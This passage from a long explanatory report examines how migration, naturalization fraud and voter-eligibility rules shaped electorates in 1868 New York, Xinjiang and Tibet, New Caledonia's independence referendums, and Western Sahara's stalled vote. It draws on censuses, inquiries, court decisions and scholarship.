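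Some certificates were issued to people who did not exist. One man testified that he had obtained more than 600 certificates, sometimes signing as both applicant and witness, and had sold them for one to five dollars each. A Democratic office-holder and two friends filled in about 75 applications, mostly with invented names, and collected the certificates without anyone appearing in court. They passed most of them to "repeaters", men who voted several times under different names. The number of certificates in the table therefore differs from the number of new voters, since some went to real immigrants who would have qualified anyway and others went to repeaters.

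The highest estimate of the year's total, 60,386, rests on weaker evidence. The pamphlet's figure includes 27,068 blank forms that were missing from the Supreme Court, on the assumption that the court had used them all. *Miss Columbia's Public School* nevertheless states as fact that 57,000 people were naturalized in October alone. Even the lower figures changed during the inquiry. A Superior Court clerk first swore to 26,226 naturalizations in October, but colleagues then called this an estimate and cut it by almost 8,000. The committee's examiner found 17,915 applications.

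*The Tweed Ring Judges*, published by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, still repeats the story that McCunn naturalized 2,109 people in a single day. That number matches the clerk's original entry for 14 October, which the court later reduced to 1,569. On the revised count, the court's busiest day was 12 October, with 2,017 naturalizations.

The Democrats carried New York State by about 10,000 votes in the 1868 presidential election, though Ulysses Grant won nationally. The number of certificates issued that year exceeded the previous record by at least 16,600. If each extra certificate had produced one enrolled voter, the Democratic margin would have grown by about 10,600 votes, using the 80 per cent turnout and 0.9 loyalty rate from the earlier examples. The certificates could therefore have changed the result in the state, but a slightly lower turnout or loyalty rate would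 reverse that conclusion. Both rates are assumptions, and repeat voting also makes the estimate rough.

### What changed afterwards

The House committee reported about a week before that Congress ended, too late for members to act on its bills. Within months, McCunn was ruling on citizenship applications again. A print in Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper, *The naturalization of foreigners in New York City*, shows him doing so on a Friday evening in October 1869. He and Barnard lost their posts in 1872, after Tweed fell from power, and a third judge, Albert Cardozo, resigned.

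In July 1870 Congress made it a federal crime to obtain, sell or use fraudulent naturalization papers. The same act let federal judges appoint people to watch registration and voting for Congress in cities of more than 20,000 people. State courts could still naturalize immigrants, and Congress waited until 1906 to limit which courts could do so and to forbid naturalization in the 30 days before a general election. If the 30-day rule had been in force in 1868, most of the certificates issued that October would have come too late for the vote.

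Punishing future fraud did not settle what to do about the papers already issued. Federal officers later arrested people who had registered to vote with Superior Court certificates from 1868, and the lawyer George Wingate contested the arrests in *Argument of General George W. Wingate*. The difficulty was much the same as in Sabah. A genuine court had issued the certificates, and an immigrant who had lived in the city for five years might have been entitled to one, no matter how carelessly the judge had acted.

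New York's scheme was less secret than Sabah's, even though reporters were shut out of the courtroom. Judges had to produce tens of thousands of papers within weeks, and their clerks kept applications that an outsider could count. Congress was taking evidence within two months of the election. In Sabah, the alleged scheme ran for at least ten years inside a department that controlled its own records. The government detained suspects without trial under the Internal Security Act, so no court tested their stories while the events were recent. The public inquiry came about two decades later, when Megat Junid was dead and much of the case depended on former officials' memories.

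## What did Han migration change in Xinjiang and Tibet?

The Han are China's majority ethnic group. Their share of the population of Xinjiang, in the far north-west, rose from about 7 per cent in 1953 to 42 per cent in 2020. In the Tibet Autonomous Region they were only 12 per cent in 2020, many of them in the capital, Lhasa. The state organized most of the early migration to Xinjiang to farm and hold a frontier. Later migrants mostly came for work. Neither Xinjiang nor Tibet holds competitive elections, so winning one cannot have been the reason for Han migration there.

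### Congresses, autonomy and the Party

Chinese voters directly elect deputies only to the people's congresses of townships and counties. County deputies elect the congress above them, and so on up through the regional congress to the National People's Congress in Beijing. The regional congress also elects the regional government. The electoral law requires more candidates than seats, but official election committees decide who is on the final lists, and no party may compete with the Communist Party for power.

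Xinjiang and Tibet are autonomous regions. Under China's constitution and its 1984 law on regional autonomy, the chairman of the regional government must belong to the group exercising autonomy, so Xinjiang's chairman is a Uyghur and Tibet's is a Tibetan. The chair or at least one vice-chair of the regional congress's standing committee must also come from that group. The congress can pass special regulations, but they need approval from Beijing. None of these rights depends on the group's share of the population, so Inner Mongolia's chairman must be a Mongol even though Mongols are fewer than one in five people there.

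The law does not reserve the most powerful post, that of regional Party secretary. *Tibet Autonomous Region*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Garma Cedain, a Tibetan, as head of Tibet's government and Wang Junzheng, who is Han, as its Party secretary. The secretary answers to the Party's national leadership. When Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, visited Xinjiang in September 2025, the regional Party committee and government both reported to him on their work, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Culture, Economy, and Technology in Alignment for Border Governance* (2025). Changing the number of Han residents would neither remove the Uyghur chairman nor let Uyghurs choose the Party secretary.

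### What the censuses show

| Census | Population of Xinjiang | Han | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 4.8 million | 7 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1982 | 13.1 million | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1990 | 15.2 million | 38 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 2000 | 18.5 million | 41 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 2010 | 21.8 million | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 2020 | 25.9 million | 42 per cent | 58 per cent |

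Almost all of the change in the Han share came before 1982. Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, made up 75 per cent of the population in 1953 and 45 per cent in 2000, according to *Xinjiang Reports High Rate of Population Increase* by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. They were still 45 per cent in 2020, when Kazakhs, Hui and other minorities made up 13 per cent. The number of Uyghurs rose from 3.6 million in 1953 to 11.6 million in 2020, but their share fell because the Han population grew much faster.

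Han settlers went mainly to northern Xinjiang, so the regional average understates the Uyghur share in the south. Uyghurs make up nearly 84 per cent of the people in four southern prefectures, according to a government white paper reported by Radio Free Asia (2021).

Tibet's early population figures are poor. The total for 1953 is a round one million, which a Chinese white paper quoted by the International Campaign for Tibet attributes to the Dalai Lama's government. The development economist Andrew Fischer explains in *The changing ethnic demography of Amdo Tibet* that the Han population of the Tibet Autonomous Region fell in the 1980s and recovered in the 1990s. His *Chinese Population Shares in Tibet Revisited* (2021) puts the Han share of the region's population at 6 per cent in 2000, 8 per cent in 2010 and 12 per cent in 2020, an increase from about 160,000 people to 445,000 over the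 two decades.

These counts leave out soldiers, and both regions are heavily garrisoned. They also assign anyone who has stayed for less than six months to the place they came from. Census day is 1 November, when most seasonal workers have left Tibet, so a summer visitor to Lhasa sees many Han people whom the census counts elsewhere. Before 2000 the cutoff was twelve months, so part of Xinjiang's apparent rise between 1990 and 2000 may come from the rule change.

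The Tibet Autonomous Region contains fewer than half of China's seven million Tibetans. Most of the others live in neighbouring Qinghai, Sichuan, Gansu and Yunnan, and the Han have been leaving many of the Tibetan areas there. If the trend of the 2010s continues, minorities will soon outnumber the Han in Qinghai.

Many people distrust Chinese figures on such a sensitive subject. Fischer thinks officials are unlikely to have falsified the Tibetan census, because it shows the Han population growing fastest in Lhasa, where such growth is most awkward to report. He also thinks local officials would need rare skill to make false figures consistent across age, births and migration. His argument is weaker for Xinjiang, which he sets aside as more controversial. After the 2020 census, the Xinjiang authorities cut their annual estimates of the Uyghur population for 2011 to 2019 by between 170,000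 and 482,000, according to the South China Morning Post's *China census*. Officials said the earlier estimates had come from samples.

Births also affect each ethnic group's share of the population. Xinjiang's natural increase fell from 10.7 per thousand people in 2010 to 3.7 in 2019. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, attributes the fall to a coercive campaign against indigenous births, while regional officials attribute it to later marriage and rising prosperity. The 2020 census is the latest full count by ethnic group.

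### Soldiers who became farmers

About 80 per cent of the Han who moved to Xinjiang under Mao Zedong, who led China until 1976, went to units of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. The government formed the Corps in 1954 from army units demobilized in the region, and gave it the job of reclaiming wasteland and guarding the border. It still answers to both Beijing and the regional government.

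*The history and legacy of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps* (Zhang, 2026), a state magazine's account, describes one of the Corps's farms near the city of Hami. A regiment arrived in 1949 and began work on its first canal in 1951. Its men dug two canals, 32 and 37 kilometres long, to bring meltwater from the Tianshan mountains to salty ground. They had orders not to eat or stay in local people's homes, and newlyweds took turns using a dugout as a bridal chamber. More than 8,000 people live on the farm now. A retired teacher leads its choir. She came at age one with her father, an army veteran from Henan, a province more than 2,000 kilometres to the east.

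The Corps became almost a second government. It combines the functions of "the Party, government, military and enterprise" and runs its own administration and courts, according to China Daily's 2015 white paper, *Historical Witness to Ethnic Equality, Unity and Development in Xinjiang*. Its settlers had their own schools and clinics and lived almost entirely apart from the local population. The Corps had 375,400 minority members in 2014, 13.9 per cent of its population, according to People's Daily Online's *White paper* (2014). That implies a total of about 2.7 million people, about 86 per cent of them Han, in a region where the Han were about 40 per cent of the population.

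The Chinese government describes this migration as development and national defence. Another white paper, reproduced in China Services Info's *Xinjiang Population Dynamics and Data*, says educated and young people "streamed into Xinjiang" at the state's call to support the borderlands. The State Council Information Office's *The History and Development of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps* (2014) presents the Corps as continuing an old Chinese practice of stationing troops on the frontier to farm and defend it. Cadres at the time spoke more bluntly of "mixing sand", meaning diluting the non-Han population of a border area. Both accounts treat a loyal population as a means of holding the border.

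### Settlers and expulsions after the Sino-Soviet split

Lachlan McNamee and Anna Zhang (2019) tested how far fear of a hostile neighbour explains this settlement. China and the Soviet Union were allies in the early 1950s, fell out in 1959, and began to reconcile in 1982. If the quarrel drove migration, the four provinces on the Soviet border should have gained more people than other provinces after 1959, and the difference should have shrunk after 1982.

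McNamee and Zhang used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in border provinces with the change in other provinces. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole country at once and of lasting differences between the two groups, but it cannot remove the effect of a separate event that struck only the border provinces in the same years. Their provincial data are household registration figures from 1949 to 1985. For Xinjiang, they also compiled county figures from 1952 to 1985 on the population of each ethnic group and the number of Corps settlers.

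The split increased migration to each border province by an estimated 6 to 15 per cent and added about 340,000 people, at a time when the average border province had a population of ten million. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of real provinces as an artificial comparison province, put the gain for the border provinces at 1.3 million. Both estimates show an increase, but its size is uncertain. Migration to the border fell after 1982, and by 1990 the Han share of Xinjiang's population had dropped from 40.4 to 37.6 per cent.

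In Xinjiang, settlers went where the border was easiest to cross. The border followed the Tianshan mountains in the south but ran between old sentry posts across low pasture in the north. The Sino-Soviet split raised the Han proportion by about 7 per cent across all counties and by 14 per cent in counties on the open northern border. Counties where China and the Soviet Union formally disputed the border received no more settlers than others, which suggests that the government feared infiltration more than it wanted to strengthen a legal claim.

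China also expelled people it distrusted. By the end of 1959, more than 88 per cent of Xinjiang's registered Soviet citizens had gone to the Soviet Union. McNamee and Zhang estimate that the Sino-Soviet split cut the number of ethnic Russians in an average county by 47 per cent, or about 8,000 people in all. They found no similar fall among Uyghurs or Kazakhs. Counties with more Russians also received more Han settlers. When about 75,000 Kazakhs and Uyghurs fled across the border in 1962, the government sealed it to keep the rest in. In these years it was apparently less worried about the Uyghurs, the largest minority, than about the small Russian minority, whose ethnic kin held power in Moscow.

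The provincial evidence is stronger than the county evidence because it includes more figures from before 1959, which show that border provinces and other provinces had been following similar paths. The famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrialization, began at almost the same time as the Sino-Soviet split, but McNamee and Zhang still found the effect after controlling for death rates and grain output.

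Their result explains the acceleration of Han settlement better than the settlement as a whole. The Corps was founded in 1954, when the Soviet Union was still China's ally. Xinjiang's Han population grew by about five million between 1953 and 1982, partly through births, while the higher estimate for all four border provinces is only 1.3 million.

The Soviet Union seems to have done the same on its side of the border. Each of the four Far Eastern regions bordering China gained an estimated 157,000 to 240,000 ethnic Russians because of the split, while the number of Chinese there fell by about a third. McNamee and Zhang do not claim to have proved the cause, since they had only five censuses to work from.

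In Tibet, by comparison, Mao's government tightly restricted Han settlement, even though Chinese and Indian troops fought on the border in the 1960s. This fits the theory that states settle open borders first, since the Himalayas are hard to cross. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that few lowland farmers could make a living at 4,000 metres.

### Does a richer state lose the power to settle?

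In *Settling for Less* (2023), McNamee argues that economic growth eventually makes this kind of policy fail. When most people farm, a government can fill a frontier by offering free land. Once cities offer better wages, people prefer to move there, and the government has to pay more and more for each settler.

McNamee compares Australia's and Indonesia's attempts to settle opposite halves of New Guinea. In 1953 a study for the Australian government estimated that attracting white settlers to the eastern half would cost about £50,000 each, or roughly a million US dollars today, and Australia gave up. Indonesia, which was far poorer, later moved 300,000 people to the western half for about $5,000 a family. *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025), a long review of McNamee's book in Spectre, gives these figures. Across many countries, McNamee finds that large movements of settlers become rare once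 national income passes about $6,000 a person.

He places China on the same path. Its eastern cities began to draw workers in the 1980s, and he sees little demographic change in Xinjiang since then. The table supports this up to 2010, but the next decade fits his account less well. China's output per head was over $9,000 by 2018, yet Xinjiang's Han population grew by 25 per cent, or 2.17 million people, between 2010 and 2020. Han from other provinces accounted for 1.95 million of that increase, according to Global Times' *Populations of Han, ethnic minorities in Xinjiang rise markedly over past decade* (2021).

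Regional officials say these people came for jobs and business opportunities in a stable and growing economy. James Leibold, who studies ethnic conflict in China, told the South China Morning Post that the pattern points to a broader policy in Beijing. Both explanations can be right, because the government can create the jobs that attract the migrants. McNamee could reply that the Han share rose by only two percentage points, and that a worker who rents a flat in Urumqi, the regional capital, does not take over land as a farmer would. His thesis holds up better as a claim about farmers than about migration in general.

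Evidence from Tibet supports the argument about cost. Since 2010, Beijing's subsidies to the Tibet Autonomous Region have exceeded the region's entire economic output. The subsidies pay for jobs that favour fluent Chinese speakers, and Lhasa's population grew by 55 per cent in the 2010s. Fischer finds that in the less subsidized Tibetan areas of other provinces, Han residents tend to leave and the Tibetan share of the population tends to rise. Haixi, a mining prefecture in Qinghai, was about two-thirds Han in 2010 after two decades of migration, but its population then fell too.

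But settlement can also fail in a poor country. Between 1956 and 1959 China moved large numbers of people to Qinghai, and almost as many left after the famine that followed. They left because the land could not support them, not because cities offered better wages.

In his review of *Settling for Less*, the historian Frederick Cooper (2024) objects more broadly that urban growth cannot explain why most empires collapsed between 1945 and 1965, because European countries had been building cities and industries since the eighteenth century, while they were also founding colonies. The book also says almost nothing about the Soviet Union, which forcibly moved whole peoples while it was modernizing. This is a serious gap in a general theory, because a state that can compel people to move does not need willing settlers. It matters less for the narrower claim about states that have to persuade people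 to move.

Spectre raises the case of Israel, a rich country with many settlers in the West Bank. McNamee answers that most of them live within commuting distance of Jerusalem or Tel Aviv, so they don't have to give up city life. He points out that Israel struggled to attract people to its more remote settlements in Gaza and removed those settlements in 2005. This change allows the theory to account for Israel, but distance from a city then matters as much as national income. The review also criticizes the book for saying little about how earlier inhabitants resist, although their resistance affects the cost of protecting each settler.

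### What numbers bring without a vote

Han migration benefits the government most directly by putting people it trusts in places it worries about. Corps farms occupy much of the northern borderland, and in 2014 the State Council called the Corps's role in maintaining stability a long-term strategy. The government still uses force as well. Human rights groups and a United Nations panel estimate that the authorities have detained at least a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities.

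McNamee believes the state turned to mass detention and birth control because it could no longer send enough settlers. This explanation fits southern Xinjiang, where Uyghurs still greatly outnumber Han, better than the region as a whole, where the Han population was growing quickly in the same decade. Cooper objects that settlement and repression were always parts of the same system of rule. If so, we can infer little about how firmly Beijing controls a place from a low number of settlers there.

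A government can also staff a region without changing its population much. Beijing sends officials to Xinjiang on temporary postings, according to Bao (2018), a working paper on the Corps. In private employment, a small number of migrants can have a large effect because most are adults looking for work in towns. Han made up 6 per cent of the Tibet Autonomous Region's population in 2000, but Fischer calculates that their number was equivalent to more than 55 per cent of all urban jobs. This proportion fell to about 40 per cent by 2010 because urban employment had more than doubled. In 2020 a third of the people in central Lhasa were Han. About a third of adults in the region cannot read, and many Tibetans learn Chinese only as a second language, so they are at a disadvantage in competing for the best-paid work. Fischer considers this disadvantage a more serious problem than Tibetans becoming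 a minority, which he does not expect.

Settlement also weakens the argument for secession. In 1953 Uyghurs made up three-quarters of Xinjiang's population. Today no group has a majority, and anyone proposing an independent state would have to say what would happen to the region's eleven million Han residents, many of whom were born there.

The effect would be greatest if Xinjiang ever voted on independence. Uyghurs are younger than average, so they would make up a smaller share of voters than of the population. Based on the age figures in the white paper on China Services Info, they were about 40 per cent of people aged 15 or over in 2020. If the age structure of other minorities is between that of the Uyghurs and that of the whole region, the Han were 47 or 48 per cent. If everyone aged 15 or over could vote, turnout were equal, and every Han voter opposed independence, then independence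 would need the support of about 95 per cent of non-Han voters. With the population shares of 1953, 54 per cent would have been enough.

The same calculation gives a much smaller effect in Tibet. With the Han at 12 per cent of the population, independence would need support from about 57 per cent of non-Han voters. The true figure would be a little higher because Han migrants are mostly of working age, and higher still if soldiers could vote.

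Nobody knows how people in either region would vote. The Kansas elections suggest that birthplace is an unreliable guide to votes, and some Uyghurs and Tibetans work for the Chinese state or depend on its subsidies. The calculation also assumes that every resident could vote. Xinjiang had 3.39 million migrants from other parts of China in 2020, according to a part of the same white paper printed by China Daily (2021). If they were all adult Han and the rules excluded them, Uyghurs would make up nearly half of the electorate and the Han a little over a third. Independence would then need about four in five non-Han votes instead of nineteen in twenty. The cut-off date for voter eligibility would therefore matter as much as decades of migration, which is why rival sides have fought over such dates where independence votes were due.

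## Who was allowed to vote on independence in New Caledonia and Western Sahara?

France held referendums on independence in New Caledonia in 2018, 2020 and 2021, and excluded about one in six registered voters from each. A majority voted to stay French every time, although most independence supporters boycotted the last vote. In Western Sahara, United Nations officials interviewed almost 200,000 people for a referendum planned for January 1992. Morocco and the independence movement could not agree on the list of voters, and the vote never took place.

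### The nickel boom and the Messmer letter

France took New Caledonia, a group of islands in the south-west Pacific, in 1853. The Kanak, its indigenous people, were still just over half of the population in 1956. A nickel boom then drew workers from mainland France and from other French islands in the Pacific, and the Kanak share fell to 46 per cent in 1969 and 42 per cent in 1976.

In a July 1972 letter to his junior minister for overseas territories, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer explained why France should want such migration. He wrote that New Caledonia was probably the last non-independent tropical territory to which a developed country could send its own citizens. Short of a world war, he argued, only a nationalist movement among the indigenous population could threaten French rule. Large-scale immigration from mainland France and Réunion would avert that danger for some years, but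 in the long run France would be safe only if people from outside the Pacific became the majority. He therefore wanted women and children to come as well as male workers. Témoignages' *Kanaky New Caledonia the Paris decision taken in 1971* includes part of the letter but calls it a decree and dates it a year too early.

Messmer stated his purpose in the letter as frankly as Westminster council did in its papers, though he wanted to hold a territory rather than win a seat. The letter is weaker evidence of what caused the migration. The boom was ending by mid-1972, so employers had already recruited many of the newcomers when he wrote. France also did not get the majority he wanted. In 1996 the Kanak were 44 per cent of the population, Europeans 34 per cent and Asians about 4 per cent, according to census figures in *Conflicting Identities and the Search for the Post-Colonial State in New Caledonia*.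 Most of the others came from elsewhere in the Pacific, especially the French islands of Wallis and Futuna.

By 2014 the Kanak share had fallen to 39 per cent and the European share to 27 per cent. Both falls are partly due to labelling, because 17 per cent of people were now counted as mixed or under no particular group. Wilson (2026), in *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France*, puts the Kanak at 41 per cent and Europeans at 24 per cent of about 265,000 people.

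In 1987 France argued at the United Nations that immigrants had not submerged the first inhabitants, and that all Caledonians had the same rights. The Kanak were still the largest group, but they made up little more than 40 per cent of the population. With equal votes for everyone, they could not win a referendum on their own, and few others wanted independence.

### Three electoral rolls

France held a referendum in 1987 in which anyone with three years' residence could vote. The main independence coalition, the Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front (FLNKS), boycotted it, and those who did vote rejected independence overwhelmingly. More violence followed. A 1988 agreement postponed a decision on independence for ten years, and the 1998 Nouméa Accord postponed it for up to twenty more. The accord gave New Caledonia wide powers of self-government, created a New Caledonian citizenship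 within French nationality, and led to three electoral rolls.

| Roll | Used for | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| General | National, European and municipal elections | The ordinary French rules |
| Referendum | The votes on independence | Customary civil status (the legal status of most Kanak); birth in the territory, with one's main interests there; or 20 years' continuous residence by the end of 2014 |
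| Provincial | The three provincial assemblies and the Congress, New Caledonia's parliament | Residence since before November 1998, usually with a ten-year minimum, or a parent who qualifies |

The provincial rule was at first less strict. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council read it as a sliding requirement, so any citizen could join the roll after ten years of residence. A constitutional amendment of February 2007 froze the roll by excluding everyone who had settled after 8 November 1998. A teacher who arrived from Lyon in early 1999 could have voted in the 2009 provincial elections under the Council's reading, but under the amendment she could never vote in one, and neither could her children unless their other parent qualified.

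In *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs*, a report for the National Assembly, Gosselin (2026) gives the number of people the provincial rules left out.

| Year | Voters on the general roll | Left off the provincial roll | Share left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 112,946 | 8,868 | 7.9 per cent |
| 2006 | 138,698 | 14,037 | 10.1 per cent |
| 2014 | 175,989 | 23,527 | 13.4 per cent |
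| 2018 | 209,338 | 41,660 | 19.9 per cent |
| 2021 | 220,273 | 43,116 | 19.6 per cent |
| 2026 | 218,789 | 37,492 | 17.1 per cent |

Migration caused only part of this rise. Before the 2018 referendum, officials automatically registered many people who had never signed up, and the number left off the provincial roll rose by 13,000 in a year. The restriction also excluded some of the people it was meant to protect. In early 2026, it excluded 10,569 people born in New Caledonia, including 4,145 with customary civil status.

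In 2021 the referendum roll held 185,004 names, about 7,800 more than the provincial roll, partly because it admitted people born in the territory. It still left out about 35,000 people, or 16 per cent of those on the general roll.

The provincial roll matters because the Congress elects New Caledonia's government. Wilson reports that between 2004 and 2014 loyalists, who want the territory to stay French, went from holding 36 of the 54 seats in Congress to 29, while independence parties rose from 18 to 25. The freeze can explain only part of this, since nobody who arrived after November 1998 could have completed ten years of residence before the end of 2008.

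The allocation of seats also helps the independence parties. The Southern Province, where most Europeans live, has 32 of the 54 seats. The province had 127,440 of the 192,552 voters on the provisional roll of June 2026, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). That is about 3,980 voters per seat, compared with 2,870 in the mostly Kanak Northern Province, which has 15 seats.

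### Why two international bodies accepted the limits

Twenty-one French citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about New Caledonia's residence rules for voting, and the Committee decided their case, *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France*, in 2002. Voters needed ten years' residence to take part in the November 1998 vote on the Nouméa Accord, and the complainants had lived there for between three and nine. Two had been born there but had lived elsewhere for part of the qualifying period. The complainants argued that the main Kanak and settler parties had made a deal to exclude everyone else, and that the long residence requirements disguised discrimination by origin.

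The committee started from the premise that a state may restrict the right to vote on objective and reasonable grounds for a legitimate purpose. The treaty that protects voting rights also protects the right of peoples to self-determination, so the committee read the two together. It reasoned that a state may limit a vote on a territory's future to the people "concerned", meaning those with strong enough ties to the place. It considered birth, family and length of residence objective signs of such ties, and a long-standing resident of any origin could qualify.

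The committee also found the limits proportionate. They applied only to ballots on self-determination, so the complainants could still vote in French national and municipal elections. Only one of the 21 complainants seemed likely to be excluded from the final referendum. On ethnic discrimination, the committee noted that the complainants had not shown how many of the excluded voters belonged to each group. This left the discrimination claim weakly tested, since a residence rule with neutral wording can still exclude mainly recent arrivals from one place.

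In *Py v France* (2005), Bruno Py argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the limits on voting for New Caledonia's Congress and provincial assemblies violated his right to free elections and discriminated by national origin. The court was more hesitant than the committee had been, and thought ten years' residence might look disproportionate in an ordinary election. But it found no violation, because the European Convention allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories and the court held that New Caledonia's history and transitional status met that test. The territory was moving towards self-determination, and the residence rule had helped to calm a deadly conflict.

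Both decisions came before the 2007 freeze, so neither dealt with a rule that could exclude a resident for life. Both also relied on the arrangement being part of a process that would end. France had told the committee that about 7.5 per cent of voters were excluded in 1998 and that the share would stay similar at later referendums unless the population changed greatly, but it had doubled by 2021.

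### Three referendums

| Referendum | Turnout | For independence | Against | Majority against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 81.0 per cent | 43.3 per cent | 56.7 per cent | 18,535 votes |
| 4 October 2020 | 85.7 per cent | 46.7 per cent | 53.3 per cent | 9,970 votes |
| 12 December 2021 | 43.9 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 96.5 per cent | 72,973 votes |

The restricted roll made the second vote, in 2020, close without changing who won. About 33,900 people on the general roll could not vote. If they had turned out at the same rate as everyone else and nine in ten had voted against independence, the majority against would have grown from about 10,000 to 33,000 votes, and the share voting against from 53 to 59 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, but most people without 20 years' residence or family roots in the territory had little reason to want it to leave France.

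Before the third referendum, Covid-19 reached New Caledonia and killed many Kanak. Independence parties asked France to postpone the vote because mourning customs made a campaign impossible. France refused, and the parties called a boycott. Votes for independence fell from 71,533 to 2,747, while votes against fell only from 81,503 to 75,720.

Loyalists say that New Caledonia has refused independence in all three referendums the Nouméa Accord provided for. The FLNKS rejects the last result. *Unfinished business over New Caledonian decolonisation*, in Asia Pacific Report, includes an address by the FLNKS delegation to the French prime minister under a headline about a "stolen" referendum. The figures do not settle how the last vote would have gone if both sides had contested it. Only about 4,200 more people voted against independence in 2021 than had voted for it in 2020, and the independence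 vote had grown by more than 11,000 between the first two referendums.

### The 2024 bill and the failure of Bougival

After the three referendums, the French government tried to reopen the provincial electoral roll. Its 2024 bill would have amended the constitution to admit citizens with ten years' residence, as the sliding rule had done before 2007. Supporters could point to an opinion from the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, that the exceptions to equal suffrage would eventually go further than the Nouméa Accord required. Independence parties objected that France was changing the electorate before the two sides had agreed on what would replace the accord.

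The National Assembly adopted the bill's first article by 135 votes to 70 on 14 May 2024, according to Datan's *Législature 16* (2024). Riots had broken out the day before. Fourteen people died over the following months, and the destruction of businesses and homes wrecked the economy. A new prime minister dropped the reform in October, according to PINA's *New Caledonia's controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead* (2024).

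Delegations from both camps signed a broader agreement at Bougival, near Paris, on 12 July 2025. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" with wider powers, a Caledonian nationality and a new provincial electorate, as Canayer (2026) explains in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*. The FLNKS coalition then rejected it. France negotiated a supplementary accord without the FLNKS in January 2026, and the Senate passed the necessary constitutional bill in February.

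On 2 April the National Assembly rejected the bill before debating its articles. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak deputy who supports independence, had defended the motion to reject it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 2 avril 2026* (2026). In committee, he blamed the 2024 bill for the uprising and said the two sides could still agree on opening the electoral roll if France did not force the matter.

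Parliament made a smaller change in May. Provincial elections, due in 2024, had been postponed three times, and the Constitutional Council would allow no delay beyond 28 June 2026. An organic law, which ranks just below the constitution, added the people born in New Caledonia who were still missing from the provincial roll. The Council approved it on 28 May, giving 10,575 people a vote in June, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). About 27,000 voters on the general roll, roughly one in eight, remained off the provincial roll.

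The parties were still far apart, even on this modest law. New Caledonia's Congress backed it by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. Loyalist members abstained because it left out the spouses of people who could already vote, perhaps 1,500 to 1,800 people. The FLNKS group voted against it, citing the rushed timetable, the legal risk and the lack of an overall agreement. Canayer observes that the opponents had accepted in 2017 that people born in the territory should vote in the independence referendums. They therefore objected partly to how France was making the change, and to giving up a bargaining point without a settlement in return.

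Loyalists have the stronger argument about individual rights, because a person who has worked and paid taxes in Nouméa for 25 years cannot vote for the assembly that sets many of those taxes. The independence side's strongest argument is that French governments encouraged the migration that reduced the Kanak to a minority, so giving every migrant a vote would let France benefit from that policy. Yet the freeze also excludes people who came decades after Messmer's letter and had no part in his plan.

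The elections on 28 June did not end the deadlock, and Merle's *Nouvelle-Calédonie et politique de Macron* (2026) describes the territory as stuck in a political and economic slump. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reported that the UPM, a small independence party, declared the Bougival process over in August but wanted to keep some of its ideas, including the new state and nationality, for later talks. In late November the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, accepted that the parties would not resume negotiations before the French president's term ends in 2027. She said this did not mean leaving everything as it was and mentioned possible changes to the organic law, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026).

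### Western Sahara's disputed list

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast between Morocco and Mauritania. Spain, its colonial ruler, counted about 74,000 Sahrawis there in a 1974 census, as it prepared for a referendum. In November 1975 Morocco sent some 350,000 unarmed civilians across the border in the Green March to press its claim. Spain gave up the territory within months, and Morocco and Mauritania divided it. The Polisario Front, which wanted independence, fought both with Algerian support, and tens of thousands of Sahrawis fled to camps near Tindouf in Algeria. Mauritania withdrew in 1979, and Morocco has held most of the territory since.

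In 1991 the Security Council approved a plan for a ceasefire in Western Sahara and a referendum in January 1992 on whether to become independent or join Morocco. Settling in the territory would not by itself give Moroccans a vote. The roll would consist of adult Sahrawis whom Spain had counted in its 1974 census, after a UN commission removed the dead and considered claims from people the census had missed.

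The 1974 Spanish census was a poor basis for a voter roll. Many Sahrawis were nomads whose families and tribes extended across the colonial borders, and others had fled to Morocco before the census was taken. Polisario wanted the roll to stay close to the census list, on which most people were likely to favour independence. Morocco proposed about 120,000 more names and began moving people from southern Morocco into camps in the territory, saying they were Sahrawis returning home. Polisario saw this as packing the electorate.

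The UN Secretary-General proposed broader criteria in December 1991. They covered five groups:

- people on the revised 1974 list;
- members of Sahrawi tribes who had been living in the territory then but whom the census had missed;
- the immediate families of people in those two groups;
- children of a Sahrawi father born in the territory;
- members of its tribes who had lived there for six years in a row, or for twelve years with interruptions, before December 1974.

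The last two groups allowed in people whose connection to the territory might depend on events decades earlier, often without documents to prove them.

Identification began in August 1994. Each applicant appeared before UN staff and two tribal elders, or sheikhs, one from each side, with observers present. Where papers were missing, officials relied on what the sheikhs remembered about the applicant's family. The sheikhs often contradicted each other, and either party could halt the work by keeping its sheikh away. The process broke down after about 60,000 interviews. It resumed in December 1997, after James Baker, a former US secretary of state who was then the UN's envoy, brokered an agreement in Houston.

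The hardest dispute over who could vote in Western Sahara concerned three tribal groupings, many of whose applicants lived in Morocco. Polisario objected to processing these applicants because Spain's 1974 census had counted few members of the groupings. The UN Secretary-General's reports give the results.

| Applicants | Interviewed | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tribes | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57 per cent |
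| The three disputed groupings | 51,220 | 2,135 | 4 per cent |
| Total | 198,469 | 86,386 | 44 per cent |

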